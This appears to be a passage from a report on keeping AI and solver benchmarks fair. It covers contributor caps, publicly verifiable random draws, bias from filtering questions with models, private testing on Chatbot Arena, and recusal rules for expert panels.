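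The Pseudo-Boolean Competition, for solvers that handle weighted sums of true-or-false variables, also has a 5 per cent cap on new problems from any one submitter, announced in its call for entries (Pseudo-Boolean Competition, 2026). In 2025, one track was so small that the cap let in only three new problems. The organisers noted in that year's *Benchmarks selection* that the cap would no longer apply to the leftover problems a year later. By then every team has had time to study them, which removes the supplier's head start. But the problems may still suit the supplier's solver, so a prolific team could build up a large share over several years.

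A 5 per cent cap also requires at least 20 contributors if competitors are to supply the whole benchmark. Only three people submitted problems to the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, which could reuse old problems. An AI benchmark that needs secret questions can't reuse those it has published, so with so few contributors it would have to find outside writers.

### Drawing from a public library

SMT-COMP doesn't ask entrants for questions. It draws them from a public library to which anyone, including a competitor, can contribute. The 2026 contest used the library's 2025 release, so a team could not add problems just before the contest that only it had studied. Winterer and colleagues set out the selection process:

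1. The organisers remove problems they consider inappropriate. They may also cut down a large family, meaning a group of similar problems from one submitter.
2. In the main track, they remove every problem that all solvers solved in under a second in the 2018–2024 contests.
3. They limit how many problems each logic, or type of problem, can supply. A logic with up to 300 problems supplies them all. One with more than 1,000 supplies 500 plus a tenth of the excess, so a logic with 21,000 problems supplies 2,500.
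4. In logics with more than 600 problems, they first pick one problem at random from each new family. They fill the remaining places by a random draw in which every problem has the same chance.
5. They scramble the files slightly, so that a solver can't easily recognise a problem from its text. Relying on such recognition counts as cheating.

A random draw stops the organisers from picking favourites, but it doesn't correct an unbalanced library. If one team wrote 40 per cent of the problems in a logic, it will have written about 40 per cent of those drawn. The limits in step 3 apply to logics, not contributors, so the only protection is the organisers' freedom to cut down large families. A fixed cap on each contributor would be more reliable.

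### A random seed that no organiser controls

A computer's random draw starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same draw. An organiser who chose the seed could try thousands and keep the one whose problems best suited a favoured solver. SMT-COMP prevents this by calculating the seed from numbers that the organisers don't choose:

seed = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) mod 2³⁰ + ⌊100 × I⌋

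- x₁ to xₙ are whole numbers that the entrants send in with their solvers. The sum leaves out any number from the organisers' own entries.
- "mod 2³⁰" means the remainder after dividing by 2³⁰, which is about 1.07 billion.
- I is the opening value of the New York Stock Exchange Composite Index, and the brackets mean that any fraction is dropped.

Suppose three entrants send in 17, 4,205 and 880,001, and the index opens at 22,345.67. The seed is 884,223 + 2,234,567 = 3,118,790.

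Organisers do not choose a number. A friendly entrant could submit the last number on an organiser's behalf, but neither would know which number to pick, because the broad share index used in the draw would not have opened yet, and entrants' numbers are final once it does. To get a particular draw, the organiser would have to control the index's opening value to the cent, since a one-cent change gives a different seed and an unrelated draw. The script is public, so outsiders can repeat the draw.

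The method works only if entrants submit their final solvers and numbers before the index value is known. Entrants could update their solvers until the end of 10 June 2026 "anywhere on Earth", which is 8 a.m. on 11 June in New York, 90 minutes before the exchange opens. The rules let the contest start only after that opening, but they refer to a timeline for the date of the index, and the timeline gives no separate date for it. If the organisers used the opening value from 10 June, a late entrant could see it and then choose a number that produced a favourable draw. Anyone who copies the method should specify which day's opening value counts.

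The seed also can't stop the organisers from removing inconvenient problems in step 1, so they should publish the remaining pool and the final script before the exchange opens.

The Pseudo-Boolean Competition uses the year as the seed for its draw, according to its 2026 *Benchmarks selection*, so it is obvious that nobody tried several seeds and chose the one they liked. But because everyone knows the seed in advance, an organiser could in theory reorder the list of problems until the draw produced the selection they wanted.

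### What a share of the questions is worth

Suppose laboratory A supplies 40 of the 200 tasks in an AI benchmark. Its model solves 80 per cent of those tasks and 60 per cent of the other 160, so it scores 64 per cent overall. Laboratory B supplies none, and its model scores 62 per cent on both groups. A's model ranks higher, although B's model is better on the tasks that A did not write.

If a cap of 5 per cent limits A to ten tasks, and its model does as well as before on each group, A scores 61 per cent and loses. The general formula is:

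score = r + s(h − r)

Here s is the share of tasks that the entrant supplied, h is its score on those tasks and r is its score on the rest. The entrant gains s(h − r) from its own tasks. For A, that is 0.20 × 20 = 4 points without the cap and 0.05 × 20 = 1 point with it.

A overtakes B when s is greater than (62 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60), or 10 per cent, which is 20 tasks. The right cap therefore depends on how close the scores are. Under the 5 per cent cap, A would gain only two points even if its model solved all ten of its own tasks, but that would be enough to put A first in many close contests.

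The organisers can also rescore each entrant without the tasks it supplied. A then scores 60 per cent and B still scores 62. This takes little work, since it needs no new tests, only a record of who wrote each task. The record should list a company, its subsidiaries and anyone it paid to write tasks as one supplier.

Rescoring this way is flawed because A's tasks still count towards B's score. Suppose B's model solves 100 of the 160 other tasks (62.5 per cent) but only 16 of A's 40. B's total is then 58 per cent, and A still wins with 60 per cent after rescoring because it wrote tasks that B's model often fails.

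A better method is to compare each pair of entrants only on tasks that neither supplied. B leads by 62.5 to 60 on those tasks. If 20 entrants each supply 5 per cent of the tasks, every pair can still be compared on 90 per cent of them. Pairwise results don't always produce a ranking, because A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. The organisers could publish the ordinary ranking and mark any pair whose order changes in the pairwise comparison.

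### Keeping only the questions a model failed

A benchmark can also be biased against a system whose developer wrote none of the questions. Designers often make a test harder by running a model on the candidate questions and discarding those it answers correctly, which leaves only the questions that model got wrong.

Suppose models X, Y and Z each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate questions. Y, from another developer, solves 450 of the questions that X solves, and Z, a later version of X, solves 550 of them. The designer keeps only the 400 questions that X failed. Y solves 150 of these (37.5 per cent), Z solves 50 (12.5 per cent) and X, if it repeats its earlier answers, solves none, although all three models solved the same number of questions in the full set.

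Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this effect with 18 language models and four existing test sets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used a filter that trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representation of the questions and removes the questions that the classifiers reliably get right. Apart from the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall, almost every model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter was based on it, and no model rose.

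The filtering also made the rankings less stable. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90 per cent before filtering. With the strongest filter, none scored above 45 per cent, and the scores were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank. The surviving questions also tended to be ones that human annotators had disagreed on. Some may have had wrong answers in the key, so a designer who filters this way should have experts recheck the key after filtering.

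These were small models by current standards, but newer work supports the same conclusion. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, studied filters in which a panel of models votes and the designer keeps the questions that few of them solve. Li proved that a model can't score higher by being on the panel than it would if an outsider took its place, provided that the designer scores the same answers that the model voted with. For example, suppose a designer keeps a question if fewer than half of four models solve it. If exactly one of the other three solves it, the question stays only if the fourth model fails it.

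On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li found that the penalty persisted when the panel's models answered in a different prompt format. When half the panel came from one line of models, other models in that line also did slightly worse, even though they had not voted.

In *Evaluating AI’s ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had discarded some tasks its internal models got right when building its FrontierScience benchmark, and that it expected the benchmark to be "somewhat biased against these models relative to others". Its GPT-5.2 still led Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 77 per cent to 76 on the 100 olympiad-style questions. If GPT-5.2 resembles the internal models, its lead might have been larger on unfiltered questions, but readers can't tell whether it does because OpenAI did not name those models.

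Here the developer handicapped itself, but a designer could use the same method against a competitor by discarding every question the competitor's model solves. The designer could still truthfully say it had kept the hard questions. Someone with no system in the ranking should therefore choose the filter models, and the benchmark's documentation should list them.

### Reducing the bias from filtering

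*APEX-Accounting* (2026) names the models it used to filter tasks: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its designers kept the ten groups of tasks on which these models performed worst. Using models from three developers spreads the penalty among them, but it may favour a developer whose model was not used.

*AGORA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about workplace documents, tested for this kind of bias. It had discarded every task that all three of its filter models solved. Two models from outside this panel solved 92 and 95 per cent of a set of 102 discarded tasks, compared with 59 and 50 per cent of the tasks that remained. The discarded tasks were therefore easy for strong models in general. A small bias against the panel's models probably remains, because they had solved every discarded task and the outside models had failed a few.

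Designers can also filter questions with models that are not in the ranking. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which tests factual accuracy, filtered one of its question sets with openly released models because it was going to evaluate commercial ones. Li's results suggest that this works less well if an open model and a commercial one are closely related.

The SAT Competition's use of MiniSat has a similar weakness. MiniSat is too old to be a serious competitor, but Froleyks and colleagues trace many of the 2020 entrants back to its code, while Kissat's code is independent. Removing the formulas that MiniSat solves quickly may therefore have disadvantaged solvers derived from it slightly more than it disadvantaged Kissat. The organisers could test this by repeating the selection with an unrelated solver as the filter and checking whether the ranking changes.

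## Controlling access to the test before scores count

A developer can benefit from seeing a benchmark's questions early, even if it wrote none of them, or from taking the test several times and publishing only its best score. The custodian, who holds the unpublished questions, therefore needs rules on who sees them, how often a developer may take the test and who learns the results.

### What a developer gains from early access

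The crudest use of early access is to train a system on the answers. GPT-4 solved all ten of a set of older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite this as a sign that the model had memorised the older problems.

A developer can also tune its system to the style of the tasks. If its staff learn that most questions on a chemistry test are about reaction yields, they can buy thousands of similar problems and train on those without breaking a promise not to train on the test.

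Publishing only the best of several private scores takes no knowledge of the questions at all.

### Seven controls

Suppose a designer has 300 chemistry problems and several developers want to try them. The designer would need these controls in roughly this order:

1. Hold out some tasks. The designer picks 100 problems at random and shows them to no developer. If a system does much better on the other 200, early access probably helped it, though with these numbers a gap of less than about 12 percentage points could be chance. Withholding only the answers, as Epoch did with some FrontierMath problems, is weak protection.
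2. Name a custodian. One person or body with no tie to a developer holds the tasks, and everyone else has to ask for them.
3. Log access. The custodian records who opened which tasks and which systems received them. Testing a closed model usually means sending every question to its developer's servers, where the company can store it. A held-out set is therefore certain to be unseen only until its first run on such a model.
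4. Give all entrants the same access at the same time. The Model Checking Contest does this by keeping its new models secret until every tool is in.
5. Limit attempts. The limit should apply to each company, since a company can easily give the same system a new name.
6. Publish every attempt, including the bad ones.
7. Retire exposed tasks. The custodian replaces them and publishes the old ones.

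Only holding out tasks and replacing retired ones take much of the experts' time. A custodian must be trustworthy and organised but needn't be a chemist, so even a small field can find one outside the field.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena, lacked several of these controls. Visitors to the site type a question, see answers from two unnamed systems and vote for the better one. The platform turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which in the platform's units gives the chance that voters prefer system A to system B as:

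P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

Here s_A and s_B are the two scores. If one system leads by 20 points, voters should prefer it about 53 per cent of the time. The test has no answer key to steal because visitors keep asking new questions.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They combined public records with private data from the AI company Cohere and about 5,800 contests they copied from the website. To find private tests, they asked unnamed systems who had made them and attributed each system to the company it consistently named. This method can produce errors because models sometimes misidentify themselves.

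Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and explained that the study began with their complaint that the platform rarely showed one of those models. They had a reason to find unfairness, so the findings that others can check deserve the most weight.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories between January and March 2025. A separate leaderboard for images had 16 more from Meta. Meta was about to release Llama 4, so its share was probably higher than usual in these months. A developer could test many variants and publish only the score of the one it released.

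The Cohere team tried this themselves. They entered two identical copies of one model without telling the platform. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The study also found that some developers received far more of the visitors' questions than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 per cent of contests, compared with 3.3 per cent for one from Reka, a small company. OpenAI received an estimated 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent. Private variants add to a developer's share. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, its share of the questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

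These questions are useful because visitors repeat them. About 7 per cent of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To estimate how much the data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the platform, with another AI model as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a general academic test.

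| Share of training data from the platform | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112 per cent, while the academic score fell slightly. Tuning to the style of a test produces this pattern, although the study does not show that any large developer trained on the data this way.

The platform had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80 per cent of the closed models and nearly 90 per cent of the open ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions. In a simulation with four models, retiring one while the mix of questions was changing altered the ranking.

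### Picking the best of several tries

Suppose a developer's variants are equally good, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows how far the highest score should be above the true score, on average.

| Variants tested | Expected gain from publishing the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
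| 50 | 22.5 points |

A standard deviation of ten points is realistic. If a system wins about half its contests, its score after n votes has a standard deviation of roughly 347/√n, or 11 points after 1,000 votes. The identical copies of Cohere's model were only 17 points apart, yet four other models ranked between them, so a gain of 15 or 20 points can move a system up several places.

When a developer tests several variants and reports only the best score, the first few tries raise that score the most. Singh and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, three variants at a time, but cutting 27 tries to three still leaves over 40 per cent of the gain. Publishing every score works better, because readers can then look at the average, which luck does not inflate.

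Variants also differ in quality, so a developer that tests many of them may find one that voters actually prefer. Collecting more votes won't remove that advantage. But that variant may suit the leaderboard's voters without being better for people who use the system for other things.

### The platform's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of the study's claims but not the count of 27 variants.

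LMArena's strongest objection is to the estimated size of the gain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported conflicting figures, about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 for twenty in the main text. LMArena replied that these numbers depended on an arbitrary choice of variance, and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The two sides disagree about the standard deviation. The study's figures imply 65 or 27 points, while LMArena's implies about 5. The formula above gives 6 for 3,000 votes, so LMArena is probably right about luck alone, but its figure leaves out real differences between variants.

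LMArena also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap between their scores could be noise. But a developer that can enter the same system twice can benefit from that noise by publishing the higher score.

LMArena objected that the 112 per cent gain does not apply to a live site with human voters, because ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the site's. A match across existing models doesn't prove that training would raise a model's score as much on the site as on ArenaHard, so the experiment shows a risk but doesn't measure how large it is there.

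The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models' share and gave its own figure of 40.9 per cent. The study's full text lists fully open-source models (8.9 per cent) separately from open-weight models (29.7 per cent), and the two add up to 38.6 per cent.

LMArena denied favouring large companies. It wrote that any developer could test as many variants as the system had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. It said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also denied that its policy was secret, pointing to rules on unreleased models that it had published in March 2024. But equal access does little for developers who don't know about it, and LMArena's promise in the same reply to "explicitly state" that every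 developer could test multiple variants suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear.

LMSYS, which then ran the leaderboard, limited the public ranking to models that outsiders could use in its March 2024 policy (LMSYS, 2024). LMArena defends this limit on the grounds that it lets people check a score by trying the model. The limit also hides the scores of rejected variants. The platform could solve this by publishing those scores unranked and under code names, with the number of variants each company tested.

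### What Arena changed, and who pays it now

LMArena promised in its reply to state that all developers could test several variants and to mark retired models clearly. It would also label scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The table compares the study's five recommendations with the later rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

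| Recommendation | Arena's later rules |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Developers can withdraw private variants, and Arena shares the results only with them |
| Set a public limit on private variants | No fixed limit, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire open and closed models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually an equal chance for each public model, with adjustments |
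| List every retired model | A public list |

Arena now labels the score of any privately tested model "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes, regardless of how many variants the developer tried. The rules don't specify how many votes are enough or mention discarding the private ones. If a score weights 2,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones equally, it keeps half of any gain that came from luck in the private votes. Counting only votes cast after release would remove that gain.

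Arena has a stricter rule on switching models. After Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released, Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A developer that wants an early place on the leaderboard must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the developer doesn't release it. The rules have kept changing in smaller ways. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) listed extra contests for new and leading models as an example of an adjustment, but the later version omits this example.

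Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests, alongside more than 400 public models. Arena still gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models, so the tests remain a source of tuning data.

Arena also has a new conflict of interest, because in September 2025 it began selling detailed performance analyses to AI developers and other businesses. By June 2026, these sales were running at $100 million a year, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). In the press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, the company named OpenAI, Google and xAI among those it works with. It raised $100 million in its first funding round in 2025, according to LMArena, and $150 million in January 2026. In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according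 to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

None of this shows that Arena changes scores for money. But a strict limit on private tests would now restrict companies that Arena wants as customers, and its investors have reason to want those customers happy.

### Which parts to keep secret

Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, answers and scoring rules. The design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, along with the evidence that it measures that ability.

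The SAT, an American university admissions test, is one model for controlling access. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the live questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit, using images it keeps secret, often even after the test is over. The institute sells no competing product, which makes the secrecy easier to accept.

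Secrecy is more worrying when the organization that holds the test questions has commercial ties. Scale AI ranks models on unpublished questions and also sells training data to developers. If that data resembles the test questions, its customers' models will do better, and outsiders can't compare the data with the questions. Truong and colleagues raise this possibility but don't show that it has happened. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University, avoids the problem by publishing almost everything, but developers can then train on its questions. Six of the seven authors on the Truong paper work at Stanford, and one of them, Sanmi Koyejo, also co-wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

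Keeping the scoring rules secret, as Truong and colleagues propose, goes too far, because a custodian with secret weights could choose them after seeing the results, to suit a customer. Truong and colleagues worry that developers will tune their systems to a known formula, and they cite economic models in which uncertainty about the weights makes people spread their effort more widely. A safer way to create that uncertainty is to publish two sets of weights and pick one at random after entries close, using a seed that nobody controls, as SMT-COMP does when it selects problems.

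*Benchmarking is Broken* proposes PeerBench, a system that keeps test tasks secret temporarily. Each contributor first registers a *hash*, a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the tasks or the scoring program. Each model takes each test once. Reviewers see small random samples while the test is live. After retiring the test, the platform publishes the tasks, the models' answers and the reviews. Developers can then use the old tasks for practice, and anyone can check them for bias.

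A hash shows that the tasks haven't changed, but not that the contributor kept them from someone at an AI company. PeerBench also lets the same person write the tasks, test the models on them and calculate the scores, so one contributor has a lot of power until reviewers notice a problem.

The fairest schedule in the proposal is to test every model at the same time on new tasks, then discard those tasks. The prototype mostly scores models on request instead, because developers want quick results and it is hard to maintain a steady supply of good tasks. A benchmark of 300 tasks that replaced a quarter of them every three months would need 300 new tasks a year. A small field could more easily run one joint test a year and leave older tasks open for practice in between.

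Until the tasks are public, readers have to trust the custodian. A custodian that sells services to developers should therefore let someone without such ties inspect the access log and a random sample of the live tasks.

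## Recusal when there are few experts

Even if the tasks stay secret, someone must still make close calls, such as whether to drop a question that may have leaked or accept an answer that differs from the key. In a small field, many of the people who could decide have worked for a developer, own its shares or write papers with its staff. Barring all of them from the benchmark could leave nobody qualified, so the organiser may have to rely on them to recuse themselves from individual decisions.

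Recusal protects judgements from conflicts of interest, but it doesn't keep the hidden problems secret. If a chemist reads the problems and then gets a job offer from a developer, she can stop marking answers but will still remember what she read. Anyone likely to need recusal often should therefore never see the problems.

### Which ties count

A financial interest is the usual trigger for recusal. Apollo Research uses this trigger, but the published parts of its policy do not specify how large the interest must be, whether a spouse's shares count, or who decides.

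In 2006, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* reported that two US research funders set disclosure thresholds of $10,000 in annual income from a related company or a 5 per cent stake in it. A percentage threshold makes little sense for large AI developers, because even 0.01 per cent of a company worth $100 billion is $10 million. Benchmark organisers could more simply recuse anyone who directly owns any shares in a ranked developer, and ignore broad index funds.

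The best-known AI standard in this area is AEF-1, by Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues (2025). Transluce describes it on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a single evaluation, which Adan and colleagues summarise as access, resources, analytic autonomy and transparency about methods. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, a weaker requirement than recusal.

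In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the checklist for asking only whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". That question misses people who left a developer last month, recently finished consulting for one or are discussing a job there. For family ties, AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman points out that no question on the checklist would catch shares an evaluator had given to a sister.

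One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). An evaluator on that project was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, and METR disclosed the talks in the report's disclosures section, which is Bak-Coleman's source, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. The tie matters more than usual because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and readers had to rely on the evaluators' judgement.

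The National Academies' 2003 policy on committees counts a pending job application, even an informal one, as a current interest, but not the possibility of applying one day. A benchmark's panel can use the same test. Members would report talks with a developer about a job on the day the talks start, and someone else would review any decision they had made since then.

Ties to a competitor matter as much as ties to the developer whose answer is in dispute. If system A is one point ahead of system B, a panel member with shares in B's developer gains when the panel rejects one of A's answers. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines together, treat a tie to any company as relevant if its product competes with a product the guideline covers. A benchmark panel should therefore recuse anyone with a financial stake in one ranked developer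 from disputes about all of them.

AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's equity stake but doesn't bar the competitor from having financial control. Bak-Coleman mentions Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025, though nothing public indicates that it has any control over the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further by ruling out evaluators that a frontier AI company owns or governs, that do other significant business with one, or that accept any reward contingent on their findings. It also asks evaluators to "disclose and mitigate" potential conflicts of interest. These conditions apply mainly to organisations and don't specify when an individual should step aside.

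A recusal rule based on co-authorship should count only papers with few authors. Humanity's Last Exam had hundreds of contributors, many of whom probably never met. If every shared paper counted, that one benchmark could disqualify much of the field. A limit of, for example, ten authors per paper would still cover the people who work together.

### How far back to look

Rules differ on whether past ties count. AEF-1's employment question covers only the present, while the journal *PNAS* counts any competing interest from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The National Academies' policy excludes interests that have ended and can no longer affect someone's behaviour.

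Four years is a reasonable disclosure period for a journal, because authors who disclose a tie can still publish. Requiring recusal over the same period would exclude many experts in AI, where people often change employers. The right period also depends on the tie. A consulting contract ends on a known date, but a former employee may hold shares in a private company for years before being able to sell them. Recusal should then last until the person sells the shares, however long ago they left. For former employees with no shares, a year is a workable compromise, although no study establishes that loyalty fades within a year.

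### Who decides, and what the person may still say

People are poor judges of their own conflicts, so they should declare their ties and let someone else rule on them. The chair is the obvious choice, but in a small field the chair may have the same ties. A university administrator or lawyer could decide instead, because checking whether someone owns shares doesn't require expertise in the field.

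The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts to vote on new drugs, can waive a conflict when it needs a particular adviser. In 2006, *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* described two tests the FDA applied: whether the interest was too small to be likely to affect the adviser's integrity, and whether the need for the adviser outweighed the conflict. Officials considered the type of interest, whose it was and how much it was worth.

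Waivers based on need are easy to abuse, because in a small field almost everyone seems irreplaceable. The National Academies' policy has a similar exception, but the conflict must be unavoidable and the Academies must promptly disclose it to the public. A benchmark that grants waivers should also publish how many people without the conflict it asked first.

An expert who can't vote may still know something the panel needs. Under the heart associations' rules, a panel member with a relevant tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations that tie affects. The *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients* (2016), which covers narrowed leg arteries, lists the sections each member did not vote on, so readers can see where ties mattered. The chair had no ties. The vice chair had an ownership interest in two medical companies and did not vote on six of the numbered sections,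 but the committee kept the vice chair's expertise for the rest of the guideline.

The weakness of this rule is that a persuasive speaker can influence more than one vote. On a panel of seven, a recused member who convinces three colleagues has done more for a developer than a single vote would have. It's safer for the recused member to submit the relevant facts in writing, answer the panel's questions and leave before the other members discuss their views. The panel loses some expertise during the debate, but it keeps a record of what the recused member told it.

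### How FDA advisers with ties voted

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) provides the best evidence on whether financial ties change votes. It compared advisers who had financial ties with those who had none, using 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 advisers on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

The results are odds ratios, where 1 means that advisers with ties were as likely as those without to favour the *sponsor*, the company seeking approval for its drug. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if advisers without ties favoured the sponsor 60 per cent of the time.

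| Adviser's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Votes for the sponsor, if untied advisers give 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to the sponsor | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Member of advisory boards only for the sponsor | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

Pham-Kanter concludes that exclusive ties bias votes and that ties to several firms do not. This is plausible because an adviser who works for every company has less reason to please any one of them. But the result for ties to several firms shows only that the study did not detect a bias. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that the gap between the estimates for exclusive ties (1.49) and ties to several firms (1.16) could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4). The figure for advisory boards is much larger and is better evidence that some exclusive ties deserve strict treatment. Even so,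 companies may invite people onto their boards because those people already like their drugs, in which case the tie did not cause the vote.

Other research found smaller effects. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval when it uses the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, advisers with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Expertise and other personal characteristics predicted votes better than conflicts did. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) covers research that found conflicts had little practical effect on vote outcomes. Advisers could still be slightly biased, because most committee votes aren't close enough for a small bias to change the result. Benchmark rankings are often close, so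 a small bias could matter more there.

An adviser with ties to several developers is probably a better choice than one who depends on a single developer. But someone who consults for four of the five companies being ranked still has a reason to mark down the fifth.

### A pool of 60 people

In a hypothetical chemistry benchmark, 60 people are qualified to sit on the seven-member panel that rules on disputed answers. Of these, 24 work for developers. Another 12 hold equity in a developer or left one within the past year, and 15 more have recently written papers with a developer's staff. If the organiser bars everyone with any of these ties, nine people remain.

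Nine people may not be enough to fill seven seats, because some will refuse. If each has an even chance of accepting, the probability that at least seven of the nine accept is (36 + 9 + 1) ÷ 512, or 9 per cent. The table shows the effect of relaxing the rule in stages.

| People allowed to serve | Number | Chance of filling seven seats | What the organiser risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with none of these ties | 9 | 9% | An empty seat, or the same few people every year |
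| Also recent co-authors | 24 | 99% | Leniency towards a colleague's employer |
| Also equity holders and recent leavers | 36 | Over 99.9% | Members who gain money from the result |
| Also developers' employees | 60 | Over 99.9% | Competitors who judge themselves and their rivals |

Admitting co-authors solves almost the whole problem of filling the seats. Admitting people with a financial stake makes filling them only slightly more likely and introduces much stronger conflicts. The organiser should therefore be strict about financial stakes and flexible about co-authorship. If every expert in a narrow speciality works for a developer, the organiser can make an exception and let one of them supply written facts without taking a seat.

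People in the pool would still withdraw from disputes about a developer that employs one of their co-authors. If the 15 with such co-authors are spread evenly over five developers, three of the 24 people in the pool would have to withdraw from each dispute. On a panel of seven drawn at random, fewer than one member would withdraw on average, and at least five would remain in 98 per cent of cases. If all 15 have co-authors at the same developer, an average of more than four of the seven would have to withdraw whenever that developer was involved. The organiser should check how these ties are distributed before choosing the panel, and appoint two or three reserves.

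Some changes could make the panel easier to fill while keeping the strict rule. If it had five members instead of seven, the chance of filling it with people from the original nine would rise to 50 per cent. Paying members might raise the acceptance rate, and at a rate of 80 per cent, the chance of filling all seven seats would be 74 per cent. A longer look-back makes the panel harder to fill. If three of the nine left a developer between one and four years ago, a 48-month rule leaves six people, too few for seven seats even if they all accept.

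### Choosing the panel by lot

An organiser who picks seven people from a pool of 24 can still favour a company by choosing people friendly to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, avoids this by drawing lots for the committee that selects many of its leaders. Under its rules, RFC 8713 (2020), the committee's ten voting members are drawn at random from experienced volunteers, and no more than two can have the same primary affiliation. If one company employed 40 of 100 volunteers, a draw without this cap would give it four seats on average.

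An older IETF document, RFC 3797 (2004), describes a way to make the draw publicly verifiable:

1. The organiser publishes a numbered list of the volunteers and doesn't change it afterwards.
2. The organiser names public sources of random numbers in advance, such as lottery results due on a future date.
3. Once the results are out, a program combines them with a counter and calculates a hash of the combination, which serves as a very large number.
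4. The program divides that number by the number of volunteers left on the list. The remainder determines who gets the seat.
5. The program removes that person, increases the counter by one and repeats the process until it has filled every seat.

The draw resembles the way SMT-COMP picks its problems, and anyone can run the same calculation and get the same names. It is especially useful for recusal because the organiser leaves a name on the list if the person's eligibility is in doubt, and skips it if it is drawn. Deleting the name after the random numbers were known would change the later picks, so an organiser who disliked the result could use a late conflict of interest to get a different one.

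A benchmark's organiser can easily copy this method, allowing only one member per employer and counting subsidiaries as part of the parent company. A lottery stops the organiser from choosing a friendly panel, but it doesn't make the pool less biased. If 15 of the 24 volunteers have co-authors at developers, a random panel of seven will include more than four of them on average. The panel may also lack anyone who knows a particular speciality, so the organiser may need a separate draw for each speciality.

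### Other ways to use fewer independent experts

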